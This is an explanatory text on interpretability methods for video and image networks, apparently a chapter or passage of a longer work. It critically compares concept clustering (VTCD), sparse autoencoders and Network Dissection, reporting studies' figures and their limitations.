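$$\min_{G\geq 0,\;C\geq 0}\ \lVert T-TGC\rVert^2$$

*T* holds the tubelet vectors, and the rows of *C* define the concepts. Each column of *TG* is a weighted average of columns of *T*, with weights given by *G*. Only *G* and *C* must be non-negative. Ordinary non-negative factorisation also requires *T* to have no negative entries, which rules out transformers because GELU can output negative values. If a head responds to hands, tubelets that cover hands in several videos should be grouped into the same concept.

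The last step measures how much each concept matters to the network's output. The obvious test is to zero the tokens that belong to one concept and see how far accuracy falls. This works for convolutional networks but has little effect in transformers, which tolerate small disturbances in their attention layers because different heads hold redundant information. VTCD therefore masks many randomly chosen concepts at once, across all heads and layers, and repeats this thousands of times. The score of concept *i* is

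$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(P(\tilde y)-P(\hat y_k)\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}[\,c_i\in C^k\,]$$

where *P* is a performance measure such as accuracy, *ỹ* is the normal output and *ŷ*ₖ is the output with the set *C*ᵏ masked. The last factor is 1 if the set contains concept *i* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two heads both track the hand, and accuracy falls by 20 points only when both hand concepts are masked. Masking either one alone doesn't lower accuracy, so testing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. If each concept is instead masked with a probability of one half, both hand concepts are missing in a quarter of the sets, and each scores 0.25 × 20 = 5. An irrelevant concept is also missing in half of those sets, so it scores 2.5. The scores rank the concepts correctly, but a positive score doesn't prove that a concept matters.

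Kowal and colleagues tested the ranking by deleting concepts from the most to the least important. The better the ranking, the faster performance should drop. On VideoMAE, VTCD had a summary score of 0.094 on this test, where lower is better. Using random crops of the video and masking one concept at a time gave 0.240, while using random crops and masking many concepts at once gave 0.157. Masking many concepts at once therefore improved the score, as did VTCD's replacement for random crops.

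### What the clusters contained

The researchers applied VTCD to four transformers. One was TCOW, which was trained on synthetic video to track objects that disappear behind or inside others. Two were versions of VideoMAE, only one of which was trained further on action labels. The fourth was InternVideo, which was trained to match videos and images with text.

| Layers | Concept | Found in |
|---|---|---|
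| Early | Regions at a particular position in space and time | All four |
| Middle | Individual objects | All four |
| Middle | Hands | All except TCOW |
| Late | A container, before something drops into it | Three |
| Late | An object in a hand, until it drops | Two |

Even the VideoMAE trained without action labels had concepts for containers and dropped objects. In the version trained with labels, the most important concept for "dropping something into something" covered the object until its release, then both the object and the container. The second most important concept covered a ring-shaped area, because it included the container but not the object.

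These results fit the later part of the edges-to-objects account and add events to it. In the early layers, however, the concepts are positions rather than the edges the account predicts. This is only weak evidence against edge detectors, because averaging over a tubelet would blur their responses. SLIC also favours compact regions, so a concept may be block-shaped because of the method. But if the concept recurs at the same position in different videos, that must come from the activations, since the factorisation compares only average keys.

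The layers that mattered most also varied with the task. In VideoMAE they were layers 6 and 12, the middle and end of the network. In TCOW, layer 3 mattered most and the last layer least.

Kowal and colleagues looked for concepts that the models share by comparing the regions covered by the most important 15 per cent of each model's concepts, using videos of two actions. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that all the concepts cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Forty sets of four concepts, one from each model, passed a threshold of 15 per cent. Their average IoU was 17.1 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for all possible sets. However, the threshold guarantees an average of at least 15 per cent, and we cannot tell from this comparison how many sets would pass by chance. DAVIS, a benchmark with hand-drawn object outlines, provides better evidence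 that the object concepts are real. The best concepts from VideoMAE, which was trained without labels, reached an IoU of 45 per cent with the true outlines, and 68 per cent after a separate segmentation model sharpened their edges.

The importance scores can also guide pruning. Kowal and colleagues ranked VideoMAE's heads in the same way and removed the bottom third. On six action classes in which something spills or tips over, accuracy rose from 37.1 to 41.4 per cent, while computation fell by 33 per cent. With half the heads removed, accuracy was 37.8 per cent. The result supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that VideoMAE can do without those heads in general. The pruned network had to do well on only six of the benchmark's 174 classes, so it could lose heads that matter for the other 168 without lowering its accuracy on these six.

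VTCD has two limitations that matter for naming. Users must tune the compactness of the tubelets by hand, and the best value differed between models. The method also works poorly for concepts that have no particular place in the frame, which likely include camera motion and lighting.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a token

An SAE can find several concepts in the same token, which a hard clustering cannot. The common TopK version, as Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) apply it in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, consists of two equations:

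$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_e),\,k\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_d\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The token *x* is a vector of *D* numbers. The SAE first subtracts *b*_pre, a learned offset of the same length. The encoder matrix *W*ₑ has *H* rows, one per feature, and *H* is much larger than *D*. Each row's dot product with the shifted token measures how well the token matches that feature, and *b*ₑ raises or lowers the result for each feature separately. After ReLU, TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the sparse vector *z*.

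The decoder matrix *W*_d has one column per feature. Multiplying it by *z* sums the columns of the active features, each weighted by the feature's strength, and adding back *b*_pre gives *x̂*, the SAE's reconstruction of the token. Each feature thus has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder column, which is the direction it contributes.

Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

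The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by a small constant *α*, reactivates features that have stopped firing. No term rewards features for being understandable. Researchers hope that limiting each token to a few features will lead training to find the ones the network itself uses.

Dokme and Vishwanath trained SAEs on VideoMAE and on DINOv2, an image network that processes each frame separately. They used 10,000 clips from Something-Something V2, with *D* = 768, *H* = 6,144 and *k* = 64, so about 1% of features are active for each token. One feature fired on flat surfaces during many actions. Another fired when someone pushed an object off a table, most strongly on the hand.

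### Features that flicker

A TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) that processes each token without reference to the frames before and after it can drop a feature even when the video barely changes. Suppose the SAE keeps only the 64 strongest features for each token, and a feature for a hand has a strength of 0.31 in one frame, ranking 64th, and 0.30 in the next, ranking 65th. The SAE outputs 0.31 for the first frame and 0 for the second, although the hand has hardly moved.

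Dokme and Vishwanath measured this flicker with lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames. It was 0.435 for the raw DINOv2 activations and 0.277 for the SAE features, a fall of 36 per cent. Smoothing the SAE features over time afterwards raised it only to 0.280 at the best setting, while the accuracy of a linear probe that recognises actions fell from 19.1 to 7.1 per cent.

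Changing the training worked better. A contrastive loss rewards the SAE for using similar features at the same position in consecutive frames. For the patch at position *p* in frame *t*, it is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},\,z_{t+1,p})/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j}\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},\,z_{t+1,j})/\tau\bigr)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The parameter *τ* sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches from slightly weaker ones. The sum runs over the patches in the training batch, so the SAE can't lower the loss by giving every patch the same features. The researchers combined this loss with a grouped dictionary, in which the first 1,228 features must also reconstruct the token on their own.

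| DINOv2 activations | Variance explained | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With contrastive loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| With contrastive loss and groups | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Same, tuned for steadiness | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

Only the last version is steadier than the raw activations, but it explains 28 per cent of the variance, compared with 45 per cent for the standard SAE. Whether the added steadiness justifies the loss in explained variance depends on the concept. A feature for "table" should stay on while the table is in view, but a feature for the moment a hand touches a cup should be on for just a frame or two, which the contrastive loss penalises. The loss also assumes that a patch shows the same thing from one frame to the next, which fails when the camera moves. On Kinetics-400,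 a set of clips with more camera motion, the contrastive SAE's probe accuracy was 30.5 per cent, still below the 33.3 per cent of the raw activations.

Settings don't transfer safely between layers either. All the figures in the table come from DINOv2's last layer. At layer 7, the contrastive loss cut probe accuracy from 11.3 to 2.4 per cent.

### What the scores for sparse features measure

Dokme and Vishwanath also tested which features the action probe relies on by setting the ten with the largest probe weights to zero, without retraining the probe. With the contrastive SAE, accuracy dropped from 20.2 to 10.9 per cent, while removing ten random features made no difference. With the standard SAE, removing the top ten lowered accuracy by only one point. The contrastive loss therefore seems to concentrate the useful information in a few features, which would make them good ones to name first.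 Oddly, removing the contrastive SAE's top 100 features lowered accuracy less, to 16.1 per cent. The researchers attribute a similar reversal in the standard SAE to interactions between positive and negative probe weights. The test doesn't show which features DINOv2 itself uses.

Their most useful warning is about monosemanticity, the degree to which a feature responds to only one concept. A common score takes the clips that activate a feature most and averages how similar they are to one another, using the activations of the network under study. VideoMAE's features scored 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36 on this measure, but both scored about 0.68 when similarity was measured with CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text. The first gap therefore depends heavily on how each network spaces out its activations, and is weak evidence that VideoMAE's features are easier to name. The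 CLIP scores of all 12 SAEs fell between 0.667 and 0.684, so CLIP may also be too coarse a measure to separate them. For image networks, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that standard scores for SAE features didn't correlate with one another.

High probe accuracy is also no evidence that a dictionary's directions correspond to anything in the network. When Dokme and Vishwanath froze the decoder at random values and trained only the encoder, probe accuracy was 19.6 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent for a learned dictionary, although the random directions were much worse at reconstruction.

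### State changes in V-JEPA 2

These warnings help in reading Tjitrahardja's November 2026 study of V-JEPA 2, which used a standard TopK SAE with *k* = 32. A linear probe classified clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person video, by whether they showed an object changing state, as half of them did. Tjitrahardja reports an AUROC of 0.751 for the SAE features and 0.702 for the dense activations. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random clip with a state change higher than a random clip without one, so 0.5 is chance.

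The SAE's probe had the advantage of receiving 524,288 inputs per clip (16,384 features at 32 time steps), while the dense probe received 32,768. Dokme and Vishwanath's results suggest that the number of inputs matters. When they searched for videos by text, SAE features ranked a correct clip first for 13.0 per cent of queries, compared with 4.6 per cent for raw DINOv2 activations and 5.4 per cent for the SAE's reconstruction, which has as many values as the raw activations. Tjitrahardja also trained the two probes with different software and settings and tested them on a single split of the data. Tjitrahardja's result shows that the sparse features retain information about state changes, but not that the SAE made this information clearer.

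This SAE reproduces 71 per cent of the layer's variance, but that is weak evidence that it has found most of the layer's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the others recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were frequent ones. A video SAE might likewise find "hand" and miss a rare event, with little effect on its error.

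Tjitrahardja could tentatively describe five features. The clearest was feature 3610, described as a hand adjusting its hold on an object. Across its 64 strongest clips, its activation tended to peak near the centre of the frame, where hands usually appear in first-person video. This is consistent with the description, but many other hand features would show the same pattern. The timing evidence is weaker. If a feature marked the start of a state change, the time of its peak should correlate with the annotated start across clips, but the largest correlation for any feature was 0.15. Tjitrahardja also did not switch any features off to see what changed. Feature 3610 can therefore plausibly be named "hand adjusting an object", but not "start of a state change".

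### Whether another training run finds the same features

An SAE starts from random weights, so a second run might produce a different dictionary. If it does, some names describe one run of the SAE more than they describe the video network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on language models, varying only the random seed, and paired their features to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30 per cent of their features. Some of the unshared features had good explanations, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run.

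Others have since reported higher agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistent features are achievable with the right design and training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three seeds at several values of *k*. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a test with only 15 features.

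| Study | Network | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, *k* = 64 | 16,384 | 52% recur in at least 95% of runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, *k* = 64 | 8,192 | 64% recur in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, *k* = 256 | 8,192 | 3% recur in both other runs |
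| *Base Models Know How to Reason* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% shared by two runs |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues matched only the decoder columns, which is easier than matching both the encoder and the decoder. Song and colleagues' headline figure of 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of features that recurred. Still, the studies agree that smaller dictionaries, fewer active features per token and longer training make a run more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less repeatable than older SAEs that penalise the total activation, but Song and colleagues found them more repeatable.

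Gerasimov and colleagues give the best account of what goes wrong. About 10 per cent of their features recurred in almost no other run, and even after very long training, about 8 per cent still did. Yet the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace. This resembles the rotated toy network, in which units A and B became A′ and B′ without changing what the layer could represent. Each SAE seems to learn different axes within a shared subspace. We can then name the subspace even if we can't name its individual features. Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones.

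Repeating the training may not always be necessary. Lim and colleagues predicted which features would recur from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features closer to their neighbours were more likely to recur, which surprised the researchers.

All this evidence comes from text. For images, Fel and colleagues measured an average similarity of only about 0.5 between TopK dictionaries trained on DINOv2. They proposed the archetypal SAE, which builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations, and its dictionaries agreed much better. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that this agreement came from starting every run with the same dictionary. On DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, ordinary SAEs with random starts ended at an average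 distance of 0.433 from each other, archetypal SAEs at 0.243, and ordinary SAEs with a shared start at 0.068. Agreement that comes from a shared start is not evidence that the features are real. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, instead ties each encoder row to its decoder column and reports better agreement between language-model SAEs with different seeds.

Whether the same video features would appear in another training run is an open question. Dokme and Vishwanath trained with three seeds and found nearly identical scores, but they didn't compare the features. Tjitrahardja's descriptions come from one dictionary, which has twice as many features as Lim and colleagues' dictionary but fewer active per token. The language results therefore aren't enough to predict confidently whether feature 3610 would appear in a second run.

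### Which candidate for which purpose

To test whether a layer represents a known concept, such as "moving left", the best choice is a direction fitted to labelled clips. Training an SAE first adds its own error and may split the concept between several features or miss it. For quantities such as angle or speed, it is wise to fit several directions together and name the subspace they span.

Clusters are easier to manage for a first survey of an unfamiliar video transformer. VTCD needs only 30 videos, and each concept comes with a region of space and time that a person can watch. It works best for objects, hands and containers, and poorly for anything that fills the whole frame or for tokens that hold several concepts at once.

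Sparse features are worth the extra effort when the concepts are unknown and overlap within the same tokens. A cautious approach is to start with a small dictionary and a small *k*, train at least three runs from independent random starts, and name only the features that recur. The contrastive loss makes sense for tracking a persistent object filmed by a still camera. For brief events, the standard SAE is safer, even though its features flicker. SAEs also make it possible to measure the variance that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and anyone who claims to have described a whole layer should report it.

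Naming single units is still reasonable for the channels of a ReLU convolution and perhaps for the neurons inside a transformer's MLP. Single units are also a useful baseline, because there is little reason to train a sparse autoencoder if people can't name its features more reliably than the layer's own units.

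## Matching units against a labelled set of concepts

To name a single unit, researchers have to decide what it responds to. The quick way is to look at the inputs that activate it most. A more careful way is to compare its activations with images in which the location of every concept is labelled. Researchers developed both approaches on still images.

### What the strongest inputs hide

The inputs that activate a unit most strongly show only the top of its activation range. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 40 on nine photographs of dogs and 15 on thousands of photographs of cats and carpets. Someone who sees only the nine dog photographs will call it a dog detector, although the weaker activations also feed into the next layer.

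Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec*, also found the opposite failure. They took the units of an image network that best matched concepts such as "dog" and "train", and tested them on every image that contained the concept. In many of these images, the unit's active region didn't overlap the object at all, often because no activation was strong enough to count. They recommend showing examples from each tenth of the range of overlap scores. For single units, only the examples from the higher tenths made sense.

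An arbitrary direction can also look meaningful when judged by the inputs that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked random directions in a network that reads handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early photograph classifier. The images that scored highest along a random direction shared a theme as clearly as those for a single unit. The researchers concluded that meaning probably lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

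### Images made to activate a unit

Feature visualisation doesn't depend on which photographs someone happened to collect. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise an activation. For a direction *v*, *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{f(x)\cdot v}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activation for image *x*. Without further constraints the search tends to produce fine, noise-like patterns, so the method also applies a random transformation to the image after each step. The results can expose a badly fitted direction. When the researchers fitted a "boat" direction to whole photographs, the synthetic images contained more water than when they fitted it to the boats' own pixels.

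Images produced by optimisation can also be puzzling. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a hidden unit for which the optimisation kept producing a yellow dog merged with a bathtub, regardless of the starting point.

A clear visualisation may be no more trustworthy. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and switches the unit's input accordingly. They used such circuits to rearrange the visualisations of the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

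Few people will encounter a network rigged in this way, so the researchers also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. If a visualisation of the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to that output as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as dissimilar to those of cat photographs as the activations of photographs from other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

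Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a function's highest and lowest points don't determine, even roughly, its values elsewhere, unless we already know that the function is very simple. For example, two units can both peak at 10 on the same synthetic image, while one outputs 9 for an ordinary hand and the other outputs 0. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a unit's name, and always together with real examples.

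*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) offers an improvement, though not a direct reply. Its method makes the synthetic image reproduce the distribution of activations that real reference images produce in several layers, rather than maximising the activation. It gives more weight to activations that matter to the target unit. For a ResNet, CLIP recognised the intended class in 66.6 per cent of the method's images, compared with 6.7 per cent for a standard method and 69.1 per cent for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people also described the images more accurately.

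This makes the images much more legible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Görgün and colleagues show that the layer just before the output represents their images similarly to real photographs of the same class, whereas Geirhos and colleagues found the mismatch mainly in earlier layers. VITAL may do better there too, since it matches activations in some of those layers. For a hidden unit, however, VITAL uses the patches that activate the unit most as reference images, so anything misleading about those patches carries over to the picture.

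### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspection of pictures with a score. Their procedure treats each convolutional unit as if it were trying to outline a concept:

1. Take a dataset in which people have marked concepts pixel by pixel. Theirs, called Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. One pixel can be "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.
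2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
3. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
4. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
5. Compute the IoU of the active pixels with each concept, adding up pixels over the whole dataset.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

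Suppose a unit has 1,200 active pixels, people have labelled 1,500 pixels "hand", and 400 pixels are in both sets. The union contains 1,200 + 1,500 − 400 = 2,300 pixels, so the IoU is 400/2,300, or about 0.17. This is over four times the required score, yet two thirds of the active pixels are not on a hand. With the same totals, 104 shared pixels would be enough for the unit to be labelled "hand".

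The fixed threshold also limits the score. If a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels and a concept covers 5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.10, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. If the active pixels were placed at random, the IoU would be about 0.005. So a unit can score 0.04, well above chance, and still miss most of the concept. If a concept covers more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, the unit can't reach 0.04 for it.

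### Concept types by layer and the human raters

Human raters checked Network Dissection's labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Raters first described each unit from the image patches that activated it most strongly, and a unit counted as interpretable if other raters accepted its description. Raters then judged whether Network Dissection's label for the same unit fitted most of the patches. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the results by type of concept.

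| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour or texture | Object or part | Automatic label accepted | Human label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 122 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 144 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 130 | 71% | 91% |

The shift from colours and textures to objects supports the edges-to-objects account, at least for this kind of network. The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where Broden has few words for what the units detect. Its vocabulary was also a problem in higher layers. In one case, people described a unit as "horizontal lines", but the procedure labelled it "crosswalk".

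The percentages make both kinds of label look better than they are, because they leave out the units that people couldn't describe. When those units are counted, raters approved the automatic label for roughly half the units in layer 5. The raters also saw only the patches that activated each unit most strongly, so their approval is weak evidence of how well a label fits the unit's weaker responses.

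The training task mattered as much as depth. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by putting video frames in order or by tracking objects, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. These networks processed still frames and were very small by current standards, so the result may not hold for VideoMAE or V-JEPA 2. It is still a reason to include textures in the vocabulary used to name units in such models.

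### The rotation test

Network Dissection made it possible to test quantitatively Szegedy and colleagues' claim that random directions are as meaningful as units. If the claim is true, rotating a layer's axes should leave the number of matched concepts about the same. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of layer 5 and counted the distinct concepts that matched at least one of the new axes. The count fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations also reduced the count, and larger ones reduced it more.

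As in the toy network, later layers can undo the rotation. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the layers above a rotated one, which gave an accuracy of 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. So the units of this network are easier to name than random axes, although the network can be almost as accurate when they aren't.

The two studies disagree largely because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the strongest activations, while Zhou and colleagues measured IoU over the whole dataset. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the images that most strongly activated a rotated axis consistently looked like heads, but the axis had a lower IoU than the best single unit. Such a difference is easy to miss when looking only at the strongest activations.

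The result fits the earlier argument about ReLU, so it may not hold for the token coordinates of a video transformer. Repeating the rotation test on those coordinates would be an easy first step before assigning concepts to any of them.

### Combining units

Beating random directions is a low bar, since a carefully chosen direction might do better than any unit. Fong and Vedaldi tested this by learning a set of weights for each concept. Their prediction for a pixel is

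$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf 1[A_k(x)>T_k]\Bigr)$$

where *A*ₖ(*x*) is the activation of unit *k* at that position and *T*ₖ is its top-0.5-per-cent threshold. The indicator **1** is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise, and *σ* squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives back the single-unit method.

On images not used for fitting, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 92 per cent of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 76 per cent in its fifth. Most of the exceptions were tiny objects or concepts with few examples. When Fong and Vedaldi limited how many units a combination could use, performance in layer 5 peaked at about eight units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

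Many concepts can also share a single unit. About 15 per cent of first-layer units were each the best single match for 20 or more concepts. Combining units raised scores five- or sixfold in networks trained without labels, compared with two- to fourfold in those trained with labels. VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 are also trained without labels, so a search limited to single units may miss much of what they encode.

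### Combining concepts

A unit may also respond to something that takes several words to describe. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept to single units and instead combined concepts using AND, OR and NOT. Suppose "cup" also has 1,500 labelled pixels and shares 400 with the unit in the earlier example, and no pixel is labelled both "hand" and "cup". Each word alone scores 0.17, but "hand OR cup" scores 800/3,400, or 0.24.

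There are too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on images of places, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some rise was inevitable, because allowing longer formulas can't lower the best possible score. But the longer formulas also sometimes corrected a unit's label. One unit was labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, but a ten-concept formula with an IoU of 0.17 showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

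Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69 per cent described a meaningful combination of concepts and 31 per cent mixed unrelated ones. These judgements depend on whether the reader sees the connection. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe a polysemantic unit until someone notices that all three have vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks.

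*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that beam search may also miss the best formula, but estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. *CoSy* (2024) notes that both Network Dissection and compositional explanations need images with marked regions and apply mainly to convolutional units.

### Masks without hand marking

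*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes the need for hand-marked regions. The user supplies a list of words, and a segmentation model assigns one of them to each pixel. Separate lists can cover objects, parts and colours. The method then searches for formulas as before. It also divides each unit's activations into five ranges and explains each range separately, so it no longer ignores weaker activations.

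For a ResNet trained on places, the formulas for the highest range had an average IoU of 0.079 with the segmentation model's labels and 0.070 with hand-marked regions. The two sets of formulas shared only 56 per cent of their concepts in that range. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for much the same object. Others were errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. The higher IoU also doesn't prove that the segmentation model's labels are better, because the two models may make similar mistakes on the same images.

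The advantage is clearer when no suitable annotated dataset exists. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a network that identifies bird species. Using hand-annotated scenes from another dataset gave its units labels such as "pool table" and "car". In a study, 100 participants rated the relevance of labels drawn from a word list suited to birds at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for the labels from the other dataset.

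Users can also extend the list when a label looks wrong. One unit had been matched to "trade name" and similar words, but appeared to respond to shop fronts. When the researchers added the missing words, the search selected them and the IoU rose. A badly chosen word does little harm, because the search drops it if it overlaps poorly. Visual patterns remain difficult to match, because segmentation models recognise objects much better than patterns. A language model can also describe the unit without a fixed vocabulary, but it does so without directly comparing regions.

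### Whether a matched unit does anything

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, considers this evidence weak. Freiesleben holds that a unit represents a concept only if it activates when the concept is present and removing the unit impairs the network's use of the concept. On the first requirement, even the best units in the 2017 examples have an IoU of only about 0.3, and Bau and colleagues never justify the limit of 0.04. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in the ResNet, while "airplane" matches up to 37 units. Network Dissection offers no evidence on the second requirement. Freiesleben discusses a follow-up, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), but considers the effects it reports too small, at about 8 per cent of class performance on average.

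The overlap criticism is partly right, because a limit of 0.04 is too low to show that a unit *is* a hand detector. But the fixed threshold keeps many scores low, and a unit with a low IoU can still detect its concept well. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a unit whose IoU with "airplane" was only 0.09. On a different dataset, a simple cut-off on this unit's activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent.

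The same study offers stronger evidence of function than the one Freiesleben discusses. It examined VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A segmentation model marked the image regions that showed each concept, and a unit counted as active when its activation was in the top 1 per cent of its range. The researchers ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one worsened recognition of a given scene. They then set groups of units to zero, without retraining the network, and tested it on new images.

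| Units removed | "Ski resort" against all other scenes | Choice among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for "ski resort" | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced the network's accuracy on that scene to 53.0 per cent, on average across all 365 scenes. Units that were important for many scenes tended to match their concepts better. This is good evidence that the network relies on small groups of units, and that many of these units have sensible names.

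This test doesn't fully meet Freiesleben's challenge, because the researchers chose the units by their effect on a scene and looked at their labels afterwards. A direct test would remove every unit labelled "snow" and check whether the network can still detect snow. The researchers came closer to this with a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 units that matched "tree" eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. But a unit in a generator helps to draw the tree, so a unit in a recognition network may behave differently.

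### Adapting the method to video

A video version would compare a unit's activations with regions labelled in both space and time. Broden has over 60,000 images, and replacing each with a 64-frame clip would mean labelling some 3.8 million frames. Neighbouring frames are similar, so a tracker could carry many labels forward, but people would still have to correct the labels when objects change shape or disappear.

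The labelled regions can be coarse. V-JEPA 2 divides a 64-frame clip into 8,192 tokens, so one label for the block of video each token covers would match the resolution of the activations. Keeping the top 0.5 per cent of activations would leave about 41 active tokens per clip on average. An open-vocabulary segmentation model could label objects and parts frame by frame.

The labelled set must include motion, because without it some units would pass the test under the wrong name. Suppose people label 2,000 tokens "hand", and in 500 of these the hand moves left. A unit is active on 450 of those 500 tokens and on 50 others that show no hand. Its IoU with "hand" is 450/2,050, or 0.22, well above the 2017 limit. Its IoU with "hand AND moving left" is 450/550, or 0.82. With only object labels, a researcher would call this unit a hand detector and could not tell from the score that the name was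 wrong.

Synthetic video is the most promising source of motion labels, because the program that renders a scene has data on where each object is and how it moves. For real video, software can estimate how far each pixel has shifted between frames, but it must then separate the object's movement from the camera's. People would still need to mark when actions and changes of state, such as "picking up" or "breaking", begin and end.

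The scoring would have to change too. A unit that responds when a hand releases a cup may be active for two frames of a 20-frame "putting down" event, which limits its IoU to 0.10 even if it covers the right region. Labels for the start and end of events would partly solve this. Camera motion fills the frame, so when it is common in the dataset, the top-0.5-per-cent rule could keep even a perfect detector's IoU below 0.04. A score that compares whole clips with and without the motion would work better for camera motion.

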